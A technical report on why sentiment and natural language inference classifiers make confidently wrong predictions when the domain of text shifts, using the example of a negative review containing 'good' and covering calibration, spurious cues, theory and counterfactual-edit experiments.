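# Confident Misclassification Under Distribution Shift in Sentiment and Entailment Tasks

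## The two tasks, the shift and what a model's confidence means

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set. Developers train it on labelled examples from particular sources, such as film reviews, photo captions or product pages. In use, it also receives text from other sources, in which people express the same opinions and inferences in different words. It can then pick a wrong label and still give that label a probability of 0.95 or more. This error is called confident misclassification, though studies differ on how high a probability counts as "confident". Because such an error looks like a correct answer and lacks the warning that a low probability would give, people who use the output have no reason to check it.

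Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it labels in use. The source domain is the kind of text in the training data, and the target domain is the kind the model then has to label.

### Sentiment classification and natural language inference

Sentiment classification means labelling a text as positive, negative or, in some versions, neutral. "An absorbing film" is positive. A harder case, which will serve as the example throughout, is this sentence:

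> The trailer looked good and the cast is good, but I left after an hour.

Most readers take it as negative, yet "good" occurs twice, and in reviews "good" usually goes with a positive label. A feature like this, visible in the wording and tied to a label in the training data, is a surface cue. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* that classifiers that ignore word order can do well on long documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome", but their accuracy on single sentences had stayed below 80% for years. Socher and colleagues built a network that combines words along the grammatical structure of the sentence, and it learned that the part after "but" dominates. That helps only partly here, because "I left after an hour" contains no word of praise or blame. Recognizing it as negative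 requires knowing that people walk out of films they dislike.

In natural language inference (NLI), or entailment, a classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) includes the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", which entails "Some men are playing a sport". "The men are asleep" would contradict that premise, and "The men are professionals" would be neutral. The standard is looser than logical proof, since Bowman and colleagues told their annotators to rely on the premise and what they knew about the world. By that standard, the walkout sentence entails "The speaker did not enjoy the film", even though the speaker could have left for another reason.

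Annotators also disagree. Five people labeled each pair that Bowman and colleagues checked. All five chose the same label for only 58% of these pairs, and a majority agreed on nearly all the rest. Some apparent errors are therefore on pairs that people disagree about.

Five datasets recur in the research:

- SNLI, the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 pairs. Nearly all its premises are photo captions, and paid workers wrote the hypotheses.
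- MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took its premises from ten genres, among them fiction, telephone calls and travel guides, and put only five of the ten in the training set. The "matched" test covers those five and the "mismatched" test covers the others.
- ANLI comes from Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, who asked people to write hypotheses that a current model would get wrong, over three rounds against progressively stronger models.
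- SST-2 is the two-label version of the film-review data of Socher and colleagues, who drew 11,855 sentences from reviews. In *GLUE* (2018), a suite of nine English tasks, the job is to predict the sentiment of a single sentence.
- IMDB, or Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all "highly polar", so lukewarm verdicts are largely missing.

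A new genre does not always lower accuracy. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. The same model scored only 60.7% on SNLI's captions, compared with 86.7% when they trained it on SNLI itself. Accuracy drops much more on ANLI, where a model that scored 92.6% on SNLI scored 31.1%, slightly below chance. But people had picked the ANLI test items because models of that family failed on them, so the figure does not estimate accuracy on ordinary text.

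The two tasks are related because an NLI model can act as a sentiment classifier without any labeled reviews. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) proposed turning each candidate label into a hypothesis and using an entailment model to test whether the text supports it. For the walkout sentence, the premise is the sentence and the two hypotheses are "The sentiment is positive" and "The sentiment is negative". The hypothesis with the higher entailment score determines the label.

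This works well. Aarab (2026) tested it in *BTZSC* on six sentiment datasets covering apps, online shopping, finance, local businesses and films. The two best NLI models averaged an F1 score of 0.90, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. Across the NLI models that Aarab compared, classification performance rose almost linearly with how well a model separated entailment from the other labels. If competence carries over from one task to the other, flaws presumably can too. An entailment model that reacts to overlapping words may also react to them when classifying sentiment.

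### Four changes between source and target

Let x be a text and y its label. The distribution p(x, y) gives how often each pair occurs in the source domain, and q(x, y) gives the same for the target domain. Taken literally, "distribution shift" covers any difference between p and q. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, notes that this would include a target domain with every label reversed, so that the source and target tasks directly contradict each other. More useful definitions specify which part of the distribution changes and which part stays the same.

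In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, p(x), changes, but the correct label for a given text, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, film critics and shoppers express approval in different words, such as "a triumph of casting" and "does the job".

The mix of labels can change. For example, a complaints inbox holds far more negative messages than a page of reviews. In pure label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same, so negative messages become more common but are written the same way. Benchmarks rarely reproduce a natural mix. SNLI, for example, has equal thirds because the workers who wrote it had to supply one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

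A cue's link to the label can change. Michel describes the standard example from NLI. People who had to write a contradiction often used "not" or "never", so negation words were correlated with the label "contradiction" in the training data. Models trained on such data perform poorly on pairs where the premise entails a hypothesis containing a negation.

Finally, the same word can be positive in one domain and negative in another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of "hot", which is praise for a pizza but a complaint about a computer's processor.

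A changed cue and a changed polarity are easy to confuse, since in both cases a word that used to predict one label stops doing so. The difference is in the word. "Hot" passes a different judgement on a laptop than on a pizza. "Good" in the walkout sentence still means good; the trailer did look good. What differs is the company it keeps. Suppose that reviewers in the source domain use "good" mostly to sum up, and reviewers in the target domain use it mostly to concede a point before a "but". The share of positive texts among those containing "good" then falls, although nobody has changed the meaning of the word or the right label for any text. In symbols, for a cue c,

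p(y | c) = Σ p(y | x) p(x | c),

where the sum runs over all texts x that contain c. The left side can move because p(x | c) moves, even with p(y | x) fixed. So a changed cue is compatible with covariate shift, and real target domains often bring new wording and unreliable cues together.

From here on, this report is mainly about those two changes, in the wording and in a cue's link to the label. The label mix and words like "hot" matter mostly because they can produce similar errors for other reasons.

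All four describe the data, but an error also depends on what the model has learned. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) distinguish these two factors in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*. A classifier should label "I like this movie" as positive because of the word "like", but it might rely on "movie" instead if films happened to get good reviews in the training data. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a surface cue in place of the meaning and works only in the source domain. Tests on source text can miss a shortcut because it causes few visible errors while the cue still predicts the label.

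### From scores to confidence

A neural classifier does not produce probabilities directly. For each label j it computes a score z_j, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax, given in this form in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_i),

with the sum over all labels i. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. The classifier picks the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

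If a model assigns scores of 2 to "positive" and −1 to "negative", the probability of "positive" is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(−1)), or about 0.95. Scores of 12 and 9 would give the same probability, since with two labels it depends only on the difference between the scores. That difference equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities. Increasing the difference from 3 to 5 raises the confidence from about 0.95 to 0.993.

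The formula does not measure whether a text resembles the training data. The probabilities have to add up to 1 over the available labels, so even a recipe or a line of computer code is classified as positive or negative, sometimes with high confidence. The theory of these models explains the arithmetic by which a single word like "good" can produce such a large gap.

How far a confidence of 0.95 can be trusted depends on the model's calibration. Under the usual definition, stated in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), a model is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

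Calibration is a property of a model's predictions over a population of texts. A calibrated model is still wrong on one in twenty of the labels it gives with 0.95 confidence, so a single confident mistake does not show that the model is miscalibrated. A group of target-domain predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 is worrying if only, say, 70% of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE), a standard summary of such gaps, averages them over groups of predictions.

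Models can be poorly calibrated even without shift. Researchers in 2005 found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-label tasks. In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that newer networks were more accurate but no longer well calibrated. A fair test of the effect of shift therefore also has to measure the same model's calibration in its source domain.

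### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

Much of the research concerns encoders, especially BERT and its successor RoBERTa. An encoder turns a whole text into a list of numbers. To make a classifier, a developer adds a small layer that converts those numbers into one score per label, then fine-tunes the model by adjusting all its weights (the numbers the network learns in training) on labelled examples. The source domain is whatever the labelled examples came from.

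A large language model can do the same job without any change to its weights, using a prompt that contains the text, the permitted labels and perhaps a few solved examples. In Aarab's tests, the prompt listed the labels as numbered options, and the model's choice was the option it gave the highest probability of coming next.

Whether fine-tuned encoders or prompted language models label sentiment better depends on the test. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned BERT-family encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IMDB, SST-2 and two topic datasets. The encoders were competitive and often ahead, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency. But *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment in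 those languages, although fine-tuned models still beat most of them on genre and topic. Neither comparison includes language models from late 2026.

Two other differences matter more than the ranking for confident misclassification. The first is that a language model's source domain is hard to identify. Its training text is vast and only partly documented, and Aarab warns that it may include public test sets, so a language model may have been trained on a dataset that is new to a fine-tuned encoder.

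The other difference is access to the model's confidence. An encoder gives a probability for every label. Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial language models often return only the label, or a substitute for its probability that cannot be compared across providers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between the probability of the output text, the confidence a model states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not. Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or output probability is the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to method, because which one performs better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers are identical. A figure for a language model's "confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it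 was obtained. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What counts as "without retraining"

Taken strictly, "without retraining" means that the model is frozen, so every weight keeps the value it had when training ended. Users can still rewrite the input, change the prompt, alter the network's internal activity while it runs, correct the output probabilities, or withhold doubtful answers.

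A method that leaves the model's weights frozen can still need labelled data. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides all the scores by a single number T before the softmax. A larger T spreads the probabilities more evenly without changing the chosen label. Practitioners usually fit T on labelled examples.

Updating a few weights on unlabelled text from the target domain is a borderline case between keeping a model frozen and retraining it. The approach is attractive because target text is usually plentiful and labels for it are not. Michel mentions two related approaches: "dynamic evaluation", in which a language model continues training during use, and a family of methods that train with unlabelled samples from the target domain. Test-time adaptation is the broader term for adjusting a model or its outputs with unlabelled target text during use. Adjusting only the outputs leaves the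 model frozen, but updating even a small share of the weights is strictly retraining. The practical drawback of updating weights is that the model in use is no longer quite the one that was tested.

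## Theory: why one word can carry a wrong label with high confidence

The walkout sentence is easiest to analyse with a classifier that gives each word a fixed number and adds the numbers. Current models are more complicated, but a sum lets us separate what makes the label wrong from what makes the confidence high.

### Adding up the words

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, works this way. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, set out its two simplifying assumptions: word order does not matter, and once the label is known, each word occurs independently of the others. Independence lets the classifier multiply the words' probabilities or, equivalently, add their logarithms. With two labels,

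log-odds of "positive" = log [P(positive) / P(negative)] + Σ log [P(w | positive) / P(w | negative)],

where the sum runs over every word w in the text, repeats included. The term for each word is its weight.

Suppose half the training reviews are positive, so the first term is zero, and "good" is e² (about 7.4) times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, which gives it a weight of 2.0. Let "left" have a weight of −0.3 and every other word a weight of zero. For "The trailer looked good and the cast is good, but I left after an hour", the log-odds are 2.0 + 2.0 − 0.3 = 3.7. The classifier therefore gives "positive" a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−3.7)), or 0.976, although the review is negative.

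Much of that confidence comes from the independence assumption. Suppose a reviewer who has written "good" once writes it again with probability r, whatever they thought of the film. The probability of two uses is then P(good | positive) × r in positive reviews and P(good | negative) × r in negative ones. The r cancels, so the likelihood ratio is still e² and the second "good" adds no evidence. The correct log-odds are therefore 1.7, which gives a probability of 0.85. About 15% of source texts with this evidence would be negative, while the classifier's probability implies 2.4%.

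Even if the model counts "good" only once, the label is still wrong, because the model learned the word's weight from the source domain. In a target domain where "good" mostly introduces a concession, the word may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, in which case its correct weight would be zero.

| Weight of "good" | Times counted | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
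|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct for the target domain) | any | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 2.0 (learned on the source domain) | once | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 2.0 (learned on the source domain) | twice | 3.7 | 0.976 |

The outdated weight changes the label, and double counting then raises confidence in the wrong label from 0.85 to 0.976. A third "good" would raise it to 0.997.

One common fix is to count each word at most once per text. Jurafsky and Martin report that this often improves sentiment classification, since whether a word occurs seems to matter more than how often. It does not help when different words are correlated, such as "good" and "enjoyable". According to lecture slides from UMass Amherst (2017), double counting correlated features can hurt both accuracy and calibration. Logistic regression also adds up word weights but learns them jointly, so correlated words do not "double count" (O'Connor,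 2020, *Logistic Regression Classifiers*). But it learns them from source text, so its weight for "good" can be just as outdated in the target domain.

The weight of 2.0 is invented, and real words can have much smaller weights. Frees and Pollack (2025) report in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet* that IMDB reviews containing "love" have an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label. On a set with equal numbers of both labels, that means a weight of at most about 0.8. An additive classifier that treats words as independent would need at least four such words to reach 0.95 confidence.

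Most of the correlation may not be due to the word. "Love" often describes something other than the film. One negative review mentions "the girl he loves" just before calling someone "an awful actor". Frees and Pollack trained a network to estimate how much the word changes the label when the rest of the text stays the same, and got 2.9%. That estimate is fragile because the method needs comparable texts with and without the word, which long reviews hardly provide, and because it overestimated effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3 on a set of online comments.

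### What carries over to transformers

Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and most large language models, can represent how "but" changes the importance of what comes before it, which naive Bayes cannot do. Their central operation is attention, which computes a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the words of the text, with weights that add up to 1.

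*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network built this way cannot reproduce a sum of word weights, except in trivial cases. The texts "good" and "good good" have the same average, because averaging two identical vectors gives the same vector. The network's output is therefore the same for both, whereas the additive classifier's log-odds rise from 2 to 4. Adding layers does not change the result.

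The proof leaves out positional encodings, which represent each word's place in the text, so Leemann and colleagues also tested unmodified models. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose labels followed a sum of word weights. When they entered the word "perfect" repeated different numbers of times, the models' outputs barely changed.

So repetition should not inflate a transformer's confidence without limit, but high confidence does not depend on repetition. Leemann and colleagues describe transformers with a simplified model, SLALOM, in which each word has a value v, which pushes towards one label, and an importance s:

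log-odds = Σ α_i v_i, with α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j).

Using invented numbers again, suppose "good" has a value of 6 and exp(s) = 10, and the other thirteen words of the walkout sentence each have a value of 0 and exp(s) = 1. The two uses of "good" then receive 20/33 of the total weight, which gives log-odds of 3.6 and a probability of 0.974. With only one "good", the probability is 0.93. Repetition therefore still raises confidence in a mixed sentence, but the log-odds cannot exceed 6. A single word with a strong value can make an averaging model about as confident as summing makes naive Bayes.

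Trained transformers also associate words with labels roughly as word counts do. Leemann and colleagues fitted SLALOM to the three models' outputs on 100 IMDB reviews. The word values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with naive Bayes weights, where 1 means the same order. SLALOM ignores word order, so this result does not show how the models handle "but". A transformer can learn that rule, but only if ignoring it causes enough training errors. When few source texts have "good" in the clause that "but" overrides, a model that relies on "good" makes few such errors.

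### Tasks in which no single word should predict the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict standard for data. In a competency problem, no single word carries information about the label, so with two labels, p(y | w) = 0.5 for every word w. They argue that a competent speaker would not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, because it can be negated or sarcastic. They therefore regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, even an intuitive one. They accept that such correlations are useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for film reviews, but they object to them in tests of whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

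They also model how the correlations arise. Imagine a pool of texts that meets the standard, and a person who collects texts from it but discards a negative text containing "amazing" with probability r. Half of the pool's texts with that word are positive, and all of those survive. The other half are negative, and a share 1 − r of those survives. In the finished dataset,

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

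A weight of 2.0 corresponds to a share of 0.88, which results from discarding about 86% of the negative texts. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share stays at 1 / (2 − r) at any dataset size.

More data does make the bias easier to detect. For each word, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. If 55% of a word's occurrences are in positive texts and p₀ is 0.5, z is 1 for 100 occurrences and 10 for 10,000. A mild but frequent correlation can therefore count as strong evidence of bias.

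Gardner and colleagues found that a very large number of words in SNLI had a z above a strict threshold. These words included ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which had the highest z for "neutral", and "there", which had the highest for "entailment". *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark of whether language models can infer mental states, uses the same test to check its answer options and those of three other benchmarks.

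A correlation in the data does harm only if a model learns it. To test whether models do, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Compared with the 50 words with the lowest z for a label, the 50 with the highest z raised that label's probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. With RoBERTa trained on RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence. Shifts of this size would rarely produce a confident error on their own, though several words favoring the same label might.

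### Why balancing the words is not enough

Adding or removing training texts until every word is equally common under each label removes the correlations between single words and labels, but a model trained on the balanced data can still fail on simple phrases. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still label all four phrases correctly by memorizing word pairs. It would then label "not very good" as positive, because that contains "very good", and would have no basis for labeling "good" alone.

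Balancing word pairs as well as single words removes too much information. Schwartz and Stanovsky compare the problem to the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the result, but the pair determines it, so balancing the pairs leaves nothing to learn. Likewise, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave no usable signal. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones, but they accept that balancing can remove some misleading ones and improve performance on new data.

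Their other objection is that full balancing is undesirable even where it is possible. Much of what a text conveys depends on context that readers have to supply, so they rely on default meanings. For example, they assume that someone who receives a gift is probably happy. A classifier should likewise label the one-word review "Good" as positive, but it could not do so if its weight for "good" were zero.

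It is also hard to balance a dataset by editing its texts. Gardner and colleagues showed that, under strong independence assumptions, edited texts lose the correlations between words and labels if half the edits change the label. In a set of IMDB reviews where every edit changed the label, the correlations in the edited texts looked no different from those in the originals.

Whether a word predicts the label is a separate question from whether changing the word would change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates the difference with a small grammar that produces sentences such as "The pizza turned out to be delicious", each with a topic, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective.

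Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" would never change a sentence's label. Suppose instead that writers negate the verb in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. "Delicious" and "isn't" then no longer predict the label, but changing either word reverses it. At any other rates of negation, at least one of the two words predicts the label. Correlations between words and labels are therefore almost unavoidable, and a statistical test alone cannot identify the dangerous ones. Eisenstein concludes that identifying them requires knowledge of the task, for example that the identity of the actors should not affect the sentiment of a film review.

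The grammar also shows how "good" could get its weight of 2.0 without anyone being biased. If writers negate the verb in 12% of both positive and negative sentences, then 88% of positive sentences and 12% of negative ones contain a positive adjective. The ratio is about 7.3, and its natural log is the weight of 2.0. In a target domain where writers negate the verb 30% of the time, the correct weight falls to 0.85, and at 50% it is zero. Eisenstein notes that frequencies like these are more likely to differ between domains than basic facts about what words mean.

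### Irrelevant cues and insufficient ones

"Pizza" and "delicious" call for different treatment. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the distinction precise with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain a cue and have a given label. It is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits took the cue's place.
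- The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that lack the cue and have a different label. It is the chance that putting the cue in would produce the given label.

A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency for the sentiment label. Joshi and colleagues call such a cue irrelevant, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" in an NLI hypothesis has a high probability of necessity, because removing it often changes the label, but a low probability of sufficiency, because its presence does not determine the label. They argue that many cues that researchers call spurious are of this second kind, including word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which misleads NLI models when the two sentences relate the shared words differently.

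By these definitions, "good" is in the same category as "not". Replacing "good" with "dull" in "The cast is good" reverses the label, but adding "good" to a complaint rarely turns it into praise. Both probabilities are averages over contexts, and in the walkout sentence "good" doesn't affect the sentiment, which would still be negative if the trailer and the cast were dull.

Deleting the cue is therefore the wrong fix. Removing "good" takes misleading evidence out of the walkout sentence, but it also takes the only evidence out of "The cast is good" and reduces "not good" to "not". The model needs to interpret "good" together with the words around it. Joshi and colleagues disagree with Gardner and colleagues on this point, arguing that a model's output should depend on a word like "not". That dependence becomes a fault when the model ignores the other words that matter.

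Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction with RoBERTa on MultiNLI. Their irrelevant cue was "!!", which they added to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of them labelled neutral. Their necessary but insufficient cue was word overlap. They then removed each cue from the model's internal representation by repeatedly finding and erasing the directions that let a simple classifier detect it. Removing "!!" made little difference to accuracy, but removing word overlap caused a large drop on the examples they measured, where the cue pointed to the wrong label.

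Balancing the labels also had different results for word overlap and "!!". When Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels and trained only on pairs with high overlap, the model did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments. The training data contained no link between overlap and label, so a leftover correlation cannot explain the failure. They suggest that the two groups require different skills. Entailments with high overlap often depend on synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while those with low overlap may require world knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. In the same test with "!!", the model performed about equally on pairs with and without it.

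Measuring the framework's two probabilities requires someone to edit texts and judge how the labels change, which Joshi and colleagues say is expensive.

### When the cue's link to the label changes

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, define dataset bias as a change in the link between cues and label from the source domain to the target domain. They split a text x into cues b(x) and meaning g(x), and assume the two are independent once the label is known. The cues are equally common in both domains, p(b) = q(b), and the meaning relates to the label in the same way. Only the relation between cues and label differs, p(y | b) ≠ q(y | b). In their example, a model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction predicts that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats".

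In the two-label case, their definition implies an exact size for the error. Under their assumptions, the log-odds of a text are

log [p(1 | b) / p(0 | b)] + log [p(g | 1) / p(g | 0)].

Only the first term differs between the domains. Suppose that, for texts containing "good", it is 2 in the source domain and 0 in the target domain. Even a model that has learned the source domain perfectly, with no double counting, then overestimates the log-odds of "positive" by 2 for every target text with "good". A text that should get a probability of 0.73 for "positive" gets 0.95. A clearly negative text that should get 0.05 gets 0.27, so the label stays right but the confidence is too low. The label is wrong when the rest of the evidence is only mildly negative, as in "I left after an hour" for a classifier that gives "left" a weight of −0.3. The independence assumption is a simplification, because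 cue and meaning are hard to separate in phrases like "not good".

The definition also explains why He and colleagues do not recommend removing cues from the training text. These words often carry information needed for the task, and the problem is their relation to the label.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, consider a harder case, in which a hidden cause u influences both the text and the label. In their example, a model learns that reviews from Amazon are mostly positive, and in use they become mostly negative. The probability of a label given the text is

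p(y | x) = Σ p(y | u, x) p(u | x),

summed over the values of u. The first factor stays fixed, but the second changes with the domain. The correct probability for one and the same text can then change, which covariate shift excludes. This matters most for texts that leave room for doubt. The walkout sentence is negative wherever it appears, but "It was good for the price" may be more often positive on one site than on another.

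### A bound on the error in the target domain

A more general result limits how much worse a classifier can do in a new domain, whatever the cues. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a set H of classifiers that output 0 or 1, for instance all the linear classifiers over a given vocabulary. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

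ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4 √[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

The left side, ε_T(h), is the share of target texts that h gets wrong. The terms on the right are:

- ε_S(h), the share of source texts that h gets wrong.
- d(S, T), a measure of how far apart the domains are for classifiers in H. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on source texts and on target texts. The largest such difference, doubled, is the divergence. The bound uses an estimate from samples of texts, for which no labels are necessary.
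- The square root, an allowance for estimating the divergence from m unlabelled texts per domain. D is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are.
- λ, the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can reach.

If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.20, λ is 0.06 and the samples are large enough to ignore the square-root term, the target error is at most 0.31. It could be far lower, since the bound covers the worst case.

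A more capable class of models can have a smaller λ. For classifiers that add up word weights, no single weight for "good" suits both domains of the running example, so λ may be large. A set of classifiers that can also represent "but" may contain one that does well in both domains, which makes λ small. However, this set also has a larger D and possibly a larger divergence. A small λ means that H contains a good classifier, but training on source text may not find it.

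The bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate, because it is numerically weak. For a linear classifier with about a thousand word weights (D = 1,000), with m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is almost 2, although no error can exceed 1. The term would be even larger for networks the size of BERT.

The bound also does not cover confidence. Every classifier in H outputs only a label, so a wrong answer at 0.51 counts the same as a wrong answer at 0.99. Multiplying all of a model's log-odds by five would leave its labels, its errors and every term of the bound unchanged, but would raise a confidence of 0.73 to 0.993. A model could therefore have a low upper bound on its target-domain error and still make each of its mistakes with near certainty.

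## Experiments that keep the words and change the meaning

If a model relies on the word "good", it should keep its answer when "good" stays in the text but the meaning changes. Researchers test this by keeping the cues, changing or destroying the meaning, and comparing the model's answers before and after. They can edit a review just enough to reverse its verdict, which should also reverse the label. Or they can remove what a reader needs to answer, such as the premise of an NLI pair, which should reduce accuracy to chance. A drop in accuracy after an edit of a few words has far fewer possible causes than a drop on a new domain, where topic, length and style all change at once.

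Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, so their figures describe old models. The methods are less dated, and in November 2026 researchers applied one of them to newer language models.

### Reviews with the verdict reversed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise 2,500 IMDB reviews. Each worker had to reverse the verdict, keep the review coherent and change nothing else. Many edits replaced praise with blame, or 3 stars with 8. Others left the praise in place. One worker changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic", and another added that there was hardly any reason to keep watching past ten minutes. When two workers revised the same review, only about a quarter of the places that either changed were changed by both, so there are clearly many ways to reverse a review.

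Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on 1,707 of the original reviews and tested them on both versions of 488 others. The support vector machine (SVM) in the table adds up word weights, as naive Bayes does, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that processes words in order.

| Model | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% |
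| SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT, trained on 19,000 reviews | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The two additive models did no better than chance on the revised reviews. Increasing the source data for naive Bayes to 19,000 reviews raised its accuracy on the originals to 84.3% but lowered it on the revisions to 42.8%, so the words that the workers left unchanged were biasing its predictions towards the old label.

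The additive models had learned to associate genre words with sentiment, such as "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. To test how well the unedited text alone predicts sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues removed the passages that had been edited to reverse each training review's sentiment, then trained models on the rest, which was compatible with either label. The SVM still classified 57.8% of intact test reviews correctly, and the LSTM 60.2%. BERT's accuracy was 49.2%, about the same as guessing, so it had learned nothing useful from the remaining text.

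BERT's loss of about five points on the revised reviews is small by comparison, and part of it may be unrelated to sentiment. Another BERT model could tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, so the editing left detectable traces. It also introduced new cues, since an SVM trained only on revised reviews scored 91.2% on revised reviews but 58.3% on originals.

A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test item, and a model passes only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) wanted experts to write the edits, ideally the people who built the dataset. They wanted this done without looking at a model's answers, because edits that target one model's mistakes mostly reveal that model's quirks.

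Gardner and colleagues wrote one edit for each of 488 IMDB reviews, reversing its sentiment. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edits, and it got both versions right for 77.8% of the reviews. When it got only one version right, it had given both the same label, as a model does when it misses the edit. People found the edits about as easy as the originals, with team members who had not written the edits scoring 93.9% on them and 94.3% on the originals. Gardner and colleagues warn that such a test can only find faults, because a model that passes may still fail on other edits.

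### Short sentences with a negation

Editing reviews is slow. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead generated test sentences from templates with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing under review. Their method, CheckList, tests one behaviour at a time on cases that should be easy, a practice borrowed from software engineering. In November 2019 they ran it on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold, and on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST-2. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system got wrong, with one example for each template.

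| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |

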